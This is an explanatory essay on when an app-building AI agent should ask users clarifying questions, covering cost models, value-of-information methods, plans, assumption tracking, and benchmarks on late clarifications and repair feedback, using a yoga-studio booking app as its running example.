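Suppose the agent's best guess about a decision is wrong with probability p, and fixing a wrong guess costs the user R minutes. If the agent builds without asking, the expected cost is p × R. If it asks, the user spends c minutes reading the question and answering it. Her answer may also be wrong, with probability e, and then she pays for the repair anyway. The expected cost of asking is therefore c + e × R. Asking is cheaper when c + e × R is less than p × R, which is the same as:

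(p − e) × R > c

The left side is the repair time the agent can expect to save by asking. Subtracting c gives the net gain. These numbers for the booking app are invented to illustrate the rule:

| Open decision | p | e | R | c | Net gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One studio or many? | 0.3 | 0 | 20 min | 1 min | 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 5 min |
| What colour are the buttons? | 0.05 | 0 | 2 min | 1 min | 0.05 × 2 − 1 = −0.9 min |
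| One studio or many, if the user doesn't know? | 0.3 | 0.3 | 20 min | 1 min | 0 × 20 − 1 = −1 min |

In the last row, the user might be a receptionist who doesn't know whether the owner plans to open a second studio. If she says so, the agent has to go back to its own guess, which is wrong 30% of the time, and the question has taken a minute without changing anything. Asking can even do harm if e is larger than p. For example, an agent that would have hidden the client list might show it to everybody because the teacher said "everyone" while thinking of the timetable.

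When a repair takes 20 minutes and a question takes one, asking saves time on average if p exceeds e by more than 0.05. So an agent that is 90% sure should still ask a user who knows the answer. R must also include harm outside the code. If showing clients each other's names would take ten hours of the teacher's time in apologies and lost business, a 1% chance of that mistake is an expected loss of six minutes, so a one-minute question is worth asking.

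Other researchers have reached much the same rule. *CAPTURE* (2026), on agents that remember users' preferences, sets the penalty for a mistake at 1. It proves that, among the policies it considers, the agent should ask when its chance of being wrong exceeds the penalty for asking plus the chance of a wrong answer. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) does the calculation for a robot diagnosing its own failure, and counts useless answers separately from wrong ones. In its example, a robot that diagnoses correctly 40% of the time should ask, because its expected penalty is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. At 80% accuracy it should act, because the penalties are 4.8 for asking and 3.0 for acting. The threshold depends heavily on the penalty for asking. If that penalty is 1, the robot should ask when its accuracy is below 82%. The threshold falls to 24% at a penalty of 6, and at 10 the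 robot should never ask.

Pu and colleagues choose which details to remove by scoring each one as criticality × (1 − guessability), which is close to R × p. The score has no equivalent of e or c, so it can be used to rank the gaps in a request, but not to tell whether the user could fill them or whether it is worth interrupting her.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to prefer questions that are relevant to the success of a software repair and that a user could plausibly answer. "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" might be relevant, but few people who report a bug would know the answer. With the small model's questions, a coding agent fixed about as many bugs as with questions from the much larger GPT-5, and the simulated user had to answer an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

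### The value of information

The general theory behind the rule dates from 1966, when Ronald Howard of Stanford published *Information Value Theory*. *The Value of Information in War* explains it with a 10% chance of heavy rain that would ruin a $500 suit. Going without an umbrella has an expected cost of $50. If an umbrella costs $20, it makes sense to buy one every time when you have no forecast. With a perfect forecast, you would buy one only before heavy rain, at an average cost of $2, so the forecast is worth $18.

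Information has value only if it could change what you do. If the suit were worth $15, the forecast would be worth nothing, because nobody would buy a $20 umbrella to protect it. Likewise, if the agent would build the same booking page whatever the teacher answered, it has no reason to ask.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this theory into a procedure for language models. Applied to the question of one studio or many, it goes like this:

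1. The agent starts with a list of things the user might want, and a language model gives each a probability. Here that is 70% for one studio and 30% for many.
2. It works out how well each app it could build would serve each possibility, and picks the one with the best average. An app for one studio has an expected repair cost of 6 minutes.
3. It drafts a few questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers.
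4. For each question, the model predicts how likely each answer is. It then adds that answer to the conversation as if the user had given it, estimates the probabilities again and picks the best app for that case. If the teacher's answer is reliable, the expected repair cost falls to zero either way.
5. The agent averages over the answers, compares the result with building now and subtracts the cost of the question. That leaves 6 − 1 = 5 minutes.
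6. It asks the question with the highest net value, updates its probabilities with the real answer and returns to step 3. When no question has a positive net value, or it reaches its limit on questions, it builds.

With one decision and two possibilities, this procedure is the same as the simple rule. It becomes more useful when one answer settles several decisions. If the teacher says she will enter all the bookings herself, the agent no longer needs to know how clients log in or whether they can see each other's names. A calculation that treated each decision separately would undervalue the question of who enters bookings.

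Dong and colleagues tested the procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, flight choices and online shopping. The usual alternative is to keep asking until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold, and someone has to tune that threshold for each task. Their procedure needed no tuning and matched or beat the best tuned method in 18 of 20 conditions. It also responded to the stakes, so when a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly guessing an animal, the agent kept asking about the patient for several rounds after the threshold method had stopped.

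The procedure did worse when the penalty for each question was high. In one game with Gemini, it scored −0.96 at the highest penalty, while an agent that asked nothing would have scored 0. The models' probabilities were also less reliable for medical diagnosis than for animals. In both cases the agent chose from a closed list of possible answers, which an app builder doesn't have. The experiments also applied the same penalty to every question, though a tenth question probably annoys a real person more than the first.

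### Which question to ask

An agent without a ready-made list can write one by drafting solutions. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) has the model generate different solutions and several candidate questions, then work out how each solution would answer each question. The agent asks the question that divides the solutions most evenly. Suppose it drafts eight versions of the booking app, all with a timetable but only four that take payment. Asking whether the teacher wants to take payment would rule out half of them, while asking about the timetable would rule out none.

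In the coding experiment, each question was a test case, such as whether a certain input should produce a certain output. After four questions, the programs passed more of the hidden tests than when the model wrote its questions without comparing solutions. The advantage was smaller for more capable models.

In a separate animal-guessing game, Kobalczyk and colleagues also tried weighting the model's solutions by the probability it assigned to each. This worked considerably worse than weighting them equally, because the solutions the model rated most likely were often not what the player had in mind. Any rule that relies on the agent's own estimate of p could fail for the same reason.

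Having the agent sketch several versions of an app and ask about the differences has two weaknesses. If all eight sketches let clients see each other's names, the agent won't ask about it. Their agreement shows only that the model tends to make the same guess, which may be wrong for this studio. The method also ignores how much a choice matters unless someone builds that in. If the eight sketches used eight different button colours, colour would rank as a good question even though it matters little.

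*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that values questions by how much they would improve the final result with a variant that ignores those stakes and values questions by how much uncertainty they remove. On ambiguous factual questions, the variant gave answers of similar quality but asked noticeably more questions. Giving an ordinary agent more time to think was not a substitute for weighing the stakes, since above the "low" reasoning setting, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions and its answers improved little.

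They also tested their agent on cooking tasks in a simulated household, where the user had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask good questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than an agent that always asked. These users were simulated too, so the result is better evidence about choosing questions than about how people feel about answering them.

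### Looking for the answer before asking

Sometimes the agent can find an answer itself instead of asking the user. The yoga teacher's cancellation rule may be on her website, and her old booking spreadsheet will show whether clients buy passes. A system called Buddy infers answers from a user's history.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) mathematically models an agent that can search existing records, ask the user, or work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. For each question, the model accounts separately for the interruption, the time the user spends answering and the delay to the task. Each failed search lowers the agent's estimate of the probability that the records contain the answer, so eventually it should ask.

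Wang and colleagues show that it can be better for an agent with plenty of other work to ask the user sooner, because the user can answer while it works. An agent with nothing else to do wastes time while it waits, so it has more reason to search first. In one of their examples, where a search has a 50% chance of success, having other work to do raises the chance that the user ends up answering from 50% to 75%, and asking this often is still the best policy. They conclude that designers shouldn't judge agents by how rarely they ask.

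For the booking app, the agent could ask about cancellations and build the timetable while it waits. If it finds the rule on the teacher's website before she replies, it can withdraw the question. It shouldn't wait too long to ask, since Gulati and colleagues found that an answer can lose value as work proceeds. The model also assumes that whatever the agent finds is correct. If the teacher changed her deadline last month and forgot to update the website, the agent will confidently use the old one.

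### Approving a plan

A plan lets the user check many decisions at once. According to Lovable's documentation, a plan typically contains an overview, a section for "Key decisions, assumptions, and constraints", the data the app will store and the order of the work. The user can edit the text directly or comment on a selected passage, and Lovable then revises only that passage. It keeps earlier versions so the user can compare or restore them. Each planning message costs one credit, whether the agent responds with a plan, a question or an answer, and any extra research by the agent costs more.

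Replit's plan is an ordered list of tasks. The user can revise it, cancel it, or approve it and have the agent build in the current session or in the background. By default, background changes wait for another review before they go into the project. Replit's agent can also list several approaches with their pros and cons. A development tool from Salesforce includes a "Non-Goals" section in its plans, a natural place to write that the booking app won't take payments.

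A plan takes time to read, and it helps only if the reader spots the mistakes. Suppose the wrong guesses in a plan would take an expected 15 minutes to repair, and the plan takes 4 minutes to read. If the teacher catches half the wrong guesses, she saves 7.5 minutes of repairs and comes out 3.5 minutes ahead. If she catches a fifth of them, she saves only 3 minutes and loses a minute overall. These numbers are invented too, but they illustrate why it matters how easy the guesses are to find.

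In *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything* (September 2026), the software developer Roland Leth complains that a plan from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, doesn't show which parts were decisions and which were defaults or assumptions. All of it reads equally well. He ends up editing the details while the plan's overall shape stays as the agent set it in the first few seconds.

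Leth's example comes from his app Reckon. The agent proposed to store the user's list of categories in the app's settings, which is the obvious place and works on one phone. Leth asked, "what about 2 devices?" Settings don't sync, so someone who used the app on a phone and a tablet would have had a different list on each. The categories had to go into the app's main data instead. That required a way to mark categories as deleted without erasing them, a step to create the starting list when someone first opens the app, and a way to remember which category is the default even if the user renames it.

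Leth says he didn't need to know the framework to ask this, but he had built apps that sync before. The yoga teacher hasn't, and she would probably have approved the line about settings without questioning it. Passing tests wouldn't have warned her either. Elsewhere in Reckon, the agent wrote tests for a situation that the app's own screens made impossible. The tests passed every time, which was part of why Leth kept a decision based on a false premise.

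Leth's remedy is to get involved earlier. He tells the agent what he is optimising for, asks for options and their trade-offs, and asks twice whether the design could be simpler. That works for a developer with his experience, but a beginner needs the agent to point out its own guesses.

### Marking the guesses

Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, tried to make an agent do this. The system produces a program and a list of the assumptions in it. Each entry shows the assumption's category, its severity, some alternatives and the lines of code it affects. For example, a request for a login system might produce code that scrambles passwords with MD5, an old and insecure method. The list flags this, and the user can choose bcrypt, a stronger method, without finding the problem in the code.

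Wu tested the system on 180 short programming tasks with 676 known assumptions, an average of 3.8 per task. The system was scored on F1, which combines the share of known assumptions it found with the share of its findings that were right (1 is perfect). The best setup using openly available models scored 0.82 when it only had to identify the right kind of assumption, such as one about error handling, and 0.66 when it had to identify the actual decision. GPT-4o scored 0.81 on the stricter test, but it had also written the list of known assumptions, so its score may be inflated.

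Even the looser scores were lower for storage and security, although the benchmark had only 13 such assumptions. In one of Wu's illustrations, the system missed that a program stored user data only in memory, so the data would be lost when the program stopped. Leth's app involved the same kind of unstated storage choice. In another illustration, the system reported that login sessions expired after an hour, but the code set no such limit. A false reassurance like that could be worse than no list, because the user would believe the limit was in place.

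So Leth's objection has only a partial answer so far. The programs averaged about 11 lines, far fewer than any booking app has, and Wu didn't test whether users make better decisions with the list. The models were also small or old by late 2026 standards, and current ones may find more.

Since the teacher probably won't read a long list, the agent also has to choose the most important points. Under skills.sh's *clarification phase*, a set of instructions for coding agents, the agent first marks every unclear point in the specification. Points about project scope, security and privacy, or changes that would break existing features always count as critical. The agent asks the user at most three questions and records what it defers as assumptions. This roughly follows the rule, but uses the category of a decision instead of an estimate of R.

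### Versions to choose from, and defaults that are easy to change

When the user can judge a decision by eye, the agent can build a few versions and let her pick, as Shihipar suggests. Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that showing someone every possible solution would extract the most information at once, but she would have to examine them all. She can compare three booking pages, but twenty would be too many. Versions help less with decisions she can't see. Leth remarks that a mediocre layout is obvious, while a mediocre data model looks just like a good one until something has to change.

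The agent can also reduce R, so that a wrong guess matters less. If it guesses a 24-hour cancellation deadline and writes that number into several parts of the program, but the teacher wants twelve, she may need a round of corrections to change it. Making the deadline a setting on the owner's page lets her change it in seconds, so the agent has little reason to ask about it.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent learned on its own to ask fewer questions when the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. Every other method they compared using the same small model needed more exchanges when corrections were allowed. This supports building first when corrections are easy, though the simulated user knew exactly what it wanted, whereas the yoga teacher may overlook a mistake.

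For mistakes she might not notice, the best default is the one with the lowest expected loss of time, even if another guess is more likely to be right. Suppose there is an 80% chance that she wants clients to see who else is coming to class, because it is a friendly studio. If the agent hides the names and is wrong, she spends two minutes flipping a switch. If it shows them and is wrong, she spends 300 minutes apologizing. The expected loss is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 minutes if the agent hides the names and 0.2 × 300 = 60 minutes if it shows them. The agent should hide the names, even though that guess is probably wrong, and tell her where the switch is.

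The default also changes the value of asking. With the names hidden by default, a perfectly reliable answer would save 1.6 minutes but take one minute to get, so the question is barely worth asking. If the agent would otherwise have shown the names, the same question would have been worth 59 minutes.

Some defaults can't be reversed with a switch. Moving Reckon's categories out of the settings meant changing how the app stored its data, and after launch it would also have meant moving the lists that users had already made. An agent that relies on reversible defaults has to recognise which of its choices will be hard to reverse, and in Leth's case the agent needed a person to point one out.

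## How a wrong assumption spreads, and when a question comes too late

The number of studios is another choice that is hard to reverse. Given the request "Build me a simple booking app for my yoga studio", an agent that doesn't ask will probably build for one studio. Suppose the teacher is about to open a second studio across town, with another teacher in charge, but left that out because she didn't think it mattered to a booking app.

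### One missing column

The agent assumes there is only one studio, without saying so anywhere in the program. Because of this assumption, the table of classes has columns for the day, the time and the teacher, but none for the place. The agent also adds a rule that no two classes can start at the same time. It then writes a test that tries to schedule two classes at six o'clock on Monday and passes if the app refuses the second.

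When the teacher mentions the second studio, the agent has to change all of these parts:

| Part of the app | What the agent built | What must change |
|---|---|---|
| Database tables | Classes and bookings with no studio column | A new table of studios, and a studio column in the other tables |
| Existing data | Bookings that don't name a studio | Every old booking gets the first studio's name |
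| Rules in the database | No two classes at the same time | No two classes at the same time in the same studio |
| Queries (the program's requests to the database) | "Fetch Monday's classes" | "Fetch Monday's classes at this studio" |
| Permissions | Whoever runs the studio sees every booking | Each teacher sees her own studio's bookings, and the owner sees both |
| Screens | The timetable opens at once, and one settings page covers everything | Clients pick a studio, and each studio has its own settings |
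| Tests | The app must refuse a second class at six o'clock | The app must accept it if it is at the other studio |

The correction also raises new questions, such as whether a ten-class pass from one studio works at the other.

Developers call this kind of change a move from single-tenant to multi-tenant software, where a tenant is a customer or group whose data the software keeps separate. Prudnikov's *37 Alembic Migrations, Zero Downtime* describes making this change in spring 2025 to FunnelBoost, a service that finds sales leads. Each record belonged to a user and now had to belong to a project that several people could share. For each of about ten tables, the team added an empty project column, filled it in for existing rows, replaced the rules about which entries must be unique, and deleted the old column. Prudnikov found replacing the rules hardest, because the program had to keep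 working under both the old rules and the new ones. The team also had to rewrite, for projects, a database routine that created default settings for every new user.

Six developers took five weeks and changed 909 files, including 284 that a tool generated. FunnelBoost was in use throughout, and part of the work was adding new features such as guest access. Changing a yoga app with five tables and no clients yet would take far less work. An agent could probably do it in one session, though it would still have to change the same kinds of parts.

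Queries are especially easy to get wrong. *Prepare Application for Migration*, Citus' guide for developers moving an application to its database system, states that "every query must identify which tenant it involves". Citus recommends running the application's tests on the changed database to find code that still needs work. But in an ordinary database, a query that doesn't name a studio still runs and returns both studios' clients, so the second teacher sees a list that is too long.

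In *Context Before Code*, Shuvo, Islam and colleagues (2026) describe finding this omission while using AI to help write a platform that several separate projects would share. Early versions of the generated code fetched records without checking which project they belonged to, even though keeping the projects apart was a written requirement from the start. The team added the checks by hand, then created several test organisations and tried to get from one into another's data, a test the yoga teacher probably wouldn't know to run. They report that the generated code usually lacked such rules unless the prompt spelled them out. This is one experienced team's account of two systems, so it can't establish how common the problem is.

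### Tests written after the code

An agent often writes its tests after the code, with the code in view. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how this affects the tests' ability to catch faults. They had five models write short Python programs and kept some that gave wrong answers. The models then wrote tests, either in the same conversation as the faulty code or in a fresh one with only the task description. Tests from the same conversation caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for those from a fresh one.

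In a related comparison, models that could see the code did only about 2 percentage points better when they also had the description. They apparently relied on the code to decide what the program should do. Asking them to reason step by step first didn't close the gap.

In these tasks, the description at least implied the right answer. But the teacher's request doesn't mention a second studio, so an agent writing tests in a fresh conversation would probably assume one studio too.

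Assumptions can also depend on one another. Wu changed one assumption in each of his 180 short programs by regenerating only the lines that seemed to depend on it. About 17% of the programs no longer compiled, mostly because the change broke code that relied on a different assumption. For example, a new way of scrambling passwords didn't fit the old code for handling a wrong password. When the model edited with the whole program in view, the result always compiled, though code that compiles can still do the wrong thing. A booking app is much longer and has many more places where one assumption relies on another.

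*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on programs built in stages, with each agent extending its own earlier code. One program, a tool for searching source code, handles only Python at first, then also JavaScript and C++, and eventually Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes its first version around Python has to do major rewrites at two later stages. Across 36 such problems, the average cost of a stage rose 2.2-fold from first to last. Later stages also have more code to read and more features to preserve, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of poor early choices.

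### Giving the agent the answer partway through

Gulati and colleagues at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers directly tested how much it matters when agents receive the missing information. Their May 2026 experiment used 84 of the incomplete tasks that Pu and colleagues had made from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests how well agents use online tools in tasks that take 6 to 20 actions, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to existing software. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) attempted all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only MCP-Atlas.

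The agents worked under seven conditions. In one they had the full request from the start. In the other six the request lacked some information, which either never arrived or arrived 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the way through, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The researchers set these points as percentages of the number of actions the same model took when it had the full request. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results don't depend on how good they were at asking. With three attempts per condition, there were 6,048 runs.

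Gulati and colleagues expected late answers to be worth less because the agent has already committed itself. They put this as a formula:

value of the answer at time t ≤ value of the answer at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. Suppose knowing about the second studio from the start would raise the chance of a correct app by 40 percentage points, from 40% to 80%. If half of the agent's actions so far depend on the number of studios, learning about the second studio now can raise that chance by at most 20 points.

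They predicted that C would rise quickly when the goal or context is missing, since those affect nearly everything the agent does. It should rise more evenly when inputs are missing, because only some steps use the data and the agent may find the right file by itself. Learning about a constraint late could do harm if the agent damages finished work while trying to make it comply.

The formula assumes that an agent can't undo its actions. That is true of sending an email, but much less so of writing code. If the agent's first and only action depends on the missing information, C is already 1 and the formula gives the answer no value, even if the agent could undo that action in seconds. Gulati and colleagues also reasoned about how C would grow instead of measuring it, so their experiment tests the predicted shapes of the curves, not the formula itself.

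### How much a late answer helps

For each point at which the information arrived, the table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A case is one model on one task.

| Benchmark and missing information | Cases | No answer | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
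| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 23 | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| MCP-Atlas, context | 5 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, context | 12 | 75 | 92 | 92 | 67 | 92 | 92 | 67 |
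| TheAgentCompany, goal | 65 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 50 | 19 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 29 |

The first row shows the sharpest drop. When agents on MCP-Atlas learned the goal after 10% of the task, they did almost as well as with the full request. By 70%, the answer no longer helped. One of these tasks asked for data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis", which meant CSV. Without that detail, the models chose JSON. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had finished in the wrong format. Converting JSON to CSV is a small job, so some of the loss probably comes from how these models handled a late message rather than from work that couldn't be undone.

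On SWE-Bench Pro, the success rate declines more gradually when input information comes later, from 100% to 75%. On MCP-Atlas, input information loses about three-quarters of its benefit between 10% and 30% of the way through the task, much the same as for goals. Compared with no answer, it added 13 percentage points at the 10% mark and 3 at the 30% mark. The input curve looks flatter than the goal curve because it starts from a much smaller gain.

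Some rows contain little information about timing. For missing constraints on MCP-Atlas, even the full request didn't help, so there was no benefit to lose by asking late. On TheAgentCompany, the agents usually failed regardless of what information they had, and they never succeeded when a constraint was missing.

Gulati and colleagues also counted as wasted any action before the message that didn't appear in runs with the full request. On TheAgentCompany, the wasted share rose from 0% when the message came 10% of the way through the task to 21.7% when it came at 90%. On MCP-Atlas, it rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. In a 20-action task, that would be less than one wasted action at the 10% point and nine or ten at the 90% point. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average rose from 0.7 wasted actions to 10.4. These figures are upper limits, because some of the actions counted as wasted may still have taught the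 agent something useful.

### Two claims in the abstract

Goal information still helped agents well after the start of a task, although Gulati and colleagues write in their abstract that it "loses nearly all value after 10% of execution". On MCP-Atlas, agents that got it at the 30% point succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 40% with no answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, the success rate was 81% when agents got it at the 30% point, 71% at the 90% point, and 46% without it. In the researchers' significance test, goal answers also helped at the 30% point, at least on tasks where agents had always failed without the information.

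They also write that putting off any kind of answer past the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than "never asking at all". The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this. All eight success rates at the 70% and 90% points are above the rate with no answer, and constraint information still adds 12 percentage points at the 90% point. The best support for the claim comes from MCP-Atlas, where agents given input information at the 90% point succeeded in 25% of cases, compared with 33% for agents given no answer. With 28 cases, that difference is about two cases. In the body of the paper, they conclude more cautiously that "there is no sharp cutoff after which clarification becomes useless".

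Small samples are a problem throughout. In the first row, the difference between 50% and 44% is a single case. In three of the four SWE-Bench Pro rows, agents did better when they received information at 10% than when they had the full request. Gulati and colleagues attribute this mainly to chance, but a separate message may also be easier to notice than the same detail inside a long request. Very short tasks also make the timing less precise. In a six-action task, the 10% and 30% messages both arrive at the first action, and some SWE-Bench Pro tasks took only one action, so all five messages came at the same point.

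Late answers can also help a lot on web tasks. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, gave six models 165 incomplete tasks on copies of real websites and supplied the missing detail 60% of the way through. The models succeeded on 8–13% of tasks without the detail and 22–55% with it, and most of the improvement came within about ten further actions.

Zou and colleagues describe a task in which the agent compares walking and driving times, then gets a message that the trip starts somewhere else. In a failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form, so it reported times for the wrong route. In a successful run, it changed the starting point and recalculated the route. A late answer can help a lot when the wrong assumption is in one form field, but the single-studio assumption is in every table, so the agent has many more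 chances to miss part of it.

### When the models chose to ask

In a second study, Gulati and colleagues let the agents decide when to ask. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each ran 100 sessions on seven office tasks from TheAgentCompany, with a simulated user who could supply the missing information.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
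|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | – |

The prompt warned the agents that the task "may be missing critical information" and told them to use the question tool. Without that warning, they might have asked even fewer questions.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks in the best window, which fits their advice to settle the goal within the first few actions. But they also report that input information stays useful until about the midpoint, and GPT-5.2 asked its first question before then, on average. The sessions also used the benchmark where the timing of an answer mattered least, so they don't show that asking earlier would have improved the results. Some delay may be sensible, because an agent has to open the files before it can tell that one is missing.

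### From repair tasks to a new app

Newer models have replaced all four models in the experiment and may be better at undoing their own work. Gulati and colleagues argue that the timing depends mostly on the task, because the models tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. This overlap was strongest on TheAgentCompany, where timing hardly mattered, so it may only mean that the same tasks were difficult for the models.

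None of the tasks involved building a new application. In a repair task, other people have already made the main decisions about the software. In a new app, the agent makes those decisions itself, many of them early. It may already have created the booking app's database by the time it has done 10% of the work, so a question about the number of studios might need to come earlier than these curves suggest. But if the agent learns about the second studio before launch, it can throw the whole app away and build it again, which is not an option once clients have booked classes and bought passes.

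The percentages therefore shouldn't be taken as deadlines for app building. The idea behind C is more useful, because it focuses on how much of the work depends on each answer. An agent that keeps working while it waits for a reply, as in Wang and colleagues' model, can build nearly the whole app before it needs to know the cancellation deadline. But it can do little more than choose the colours and write the welcome page without knowing how many studios there are, so it should ask about that before it creates the first table.

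## Whether feedback after the first build repairs the damage

If the agent creates its tables without asking about the studios, the yoga teacher can still correct it when she sees the app. The agents in Gulati and colleagues' experiment got one late message in the middle of a task, but someone using an app builder can look at a finished version, complain, get a new version and complain again.

*Asuka-Bench*, which Wang and colleagues released in June 2026, tests how much this back-and-forth repairs. On each of its 50 websites, a simulated user complains about whatever a browser agent finds broken. The hidden specifications supply 784 tests, about 16 per site: 129 check that something is on the page, 492 check that it works, and 163 check how the site handles bad input or missing data. Wang and colleagues ran eight models in two agent frameworks (the software that lets a model edit files and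 run commands), for 13 combinations. The three rounds were a first build and two repairs.

### One website in three versions

One of the 50 sites ranks suppliers for a purchasing department. The vague request is for resource and quality scores, a ranked list with search and filters, a radar chart of each supplier's strengths, a way to compare several suppliers, and messages where data is missing or wrong. The specification adds the exact rules. For example, a shorter delivery time must raise a supplier's score. A supplier with too little data for an overall score must drop out of the ranking, and the user must be able to find out why.

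The site has 16 tests, each with three or four parts, and must satisfy every part of a test to pass it. The browser agent skips a test if the test depends on a feature that is mostly broken. For instance, if the overall score is wrong, the agent doesn't check what happens when data is missing. The simulated user therefore complains about the underlying problem, not the problems it causes. In a comparison using four models, skipping these tests raised the share of reported failures that agents fixed in the first repair by an average of 10.5 percentage points.

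Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 6 of the 16 tests with its first build, 11 after one repair and 14 after two. The two tests it still failed covered comparing several suppliers and what the radar chart does when it can't calculate a score. The vague request mentioned both comparisons and messages for bad data, so missing information can't fully explain these failures.

Agents also misunderstood some complaints. In a case study of a social media site, the simulated user pointed out that the publishing page showed the name of a chosen file instead of a small preview. The agent treated this as a problem with the label and didn't add the preview, though it fixed the other three faults.

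### Two repairs against a full specification

Wang and colleagues also gave six of the models the full specification and let them build once, with no repairs. The table gives pass rates for four of these models, weighted toward harder tests.

| Model | Full specification, one build | Vague request, first build | After one repair | After two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.1% | 55.7% | 82.4% | 89.4% |
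| GPT-5.4 | 68.1% | 49.7% | 80.3% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 54.8% | 41.3% | 60.4% | 70.1% |
| GLM-5 | 50.1% | 40.8% | 66.5% | 76.6% |

Across the six models, the vague request lowered the pass rate of the first build by 9 to 18 points. After two repairs, every model scored 8.7 to 26.6 points higher than it had with the full specification. The four models in the table had already passed that score after one repair. The first repair added about 25 points, and the second added 7 to 13.

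The best combination, GPT-5.4 in the OpenHands framework, passed 90.1% of the tests after two repairs, but it passed every test on only 52% of the sites. If failures had fallen at random, a site with 16 tests would have had only about a one-in-five chance of passing them all, so the failures were concentrated on some sites. GPT-5.4 passed 98% of the tests that check whether something is on the page, but 86% of those that involve bad input or missing data.

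A model's score on its first build doesn't reliably predict how well the model repairs that build. In the same framework, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5-Plus scored 44.3% and 40.2% on their first builds. After two repairs, Kimi reached 86.6% and Qwen 72.9%.

Wang and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.6 continue for eight rounds to check that the tests were achievable, and by then it had passed every test on all 50 sites. So the vague requests did no permanent damage to these sites, as long as someone kept reporting the failures.

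### How much of the gain came from missing information

The agents with the vague request got extra attempts as well as extra information. Those with the full specification had no chance to fix their bugs, and the four in the table still failed between 32% and 50% of the tests.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first build failed 44.3% of the tests with the vague request and 31.9% with the full specification. The difference of 12.4 points, a little more than a quarter of the failures with the vague request, is a rough measure of the harm from vagueness. The two repairs then raised the pass rate by 33.7 points. Most of the failures they fixed would probably have occurred even with the full specification.

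A fairer comparison would also give two repairs to the agents with the full specification. About a quarter of Claude Sonnet 4.6's initial failures on the vague requests remained after two repairs. If the same share remained with the full specification, the model would finish at about 92%, compared with 89% from the vague requests. This is only a guess, but a full specification might still help a little after two repairs. The experiment also has no group in which the agent can ask questions first, so we can't tell from it whether correcting afterwards works better than asking.

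*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark, got the opposite result on 75 tasks that involve changing existing software. When agents got all the requirements at the start, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 48.0%. When a simulated user started with a vague request and revealed the requirements gradually, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 26.7% and cost 2.3 times as much to run, while GPT-5.5 solved 24.7% and cost 3.5 times as much. The final tests were the same in both conditions.

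Raghavendra and colleagues had a model classify the reasons for failure. Forgotten requirements and ordinary technical bugs each accounted for about a third of the labels it assigned. Another 12% or so marked cases where the simulated user had never passed on a requirement, so the agent wasn't at fault.

The simulated user in *SWE-INTERACT* has the full requirements and can read the agent's code, but it can't run anything. The one in *Asuka-Bench* gets a report of every test the site failed. The tasks also differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but the *Asuka-Bench* agents may have improved so much mainly because the simulated user told them exactly what was broken.

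Few real users could do that. The browser agent works through a list drawn from the hidden specification, which includes cases such as text where a number should be. People who checked its work agreed with 93% of its judgements, so its reports are accurate. A yoga teacher trying out her app has no such list, so she would probably notice far fewer faults, and she might also give up. Unlike the simulated user in *Asuka-Bench*, the one in *SWE-Journey* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, can lose confidence and abandon the session.

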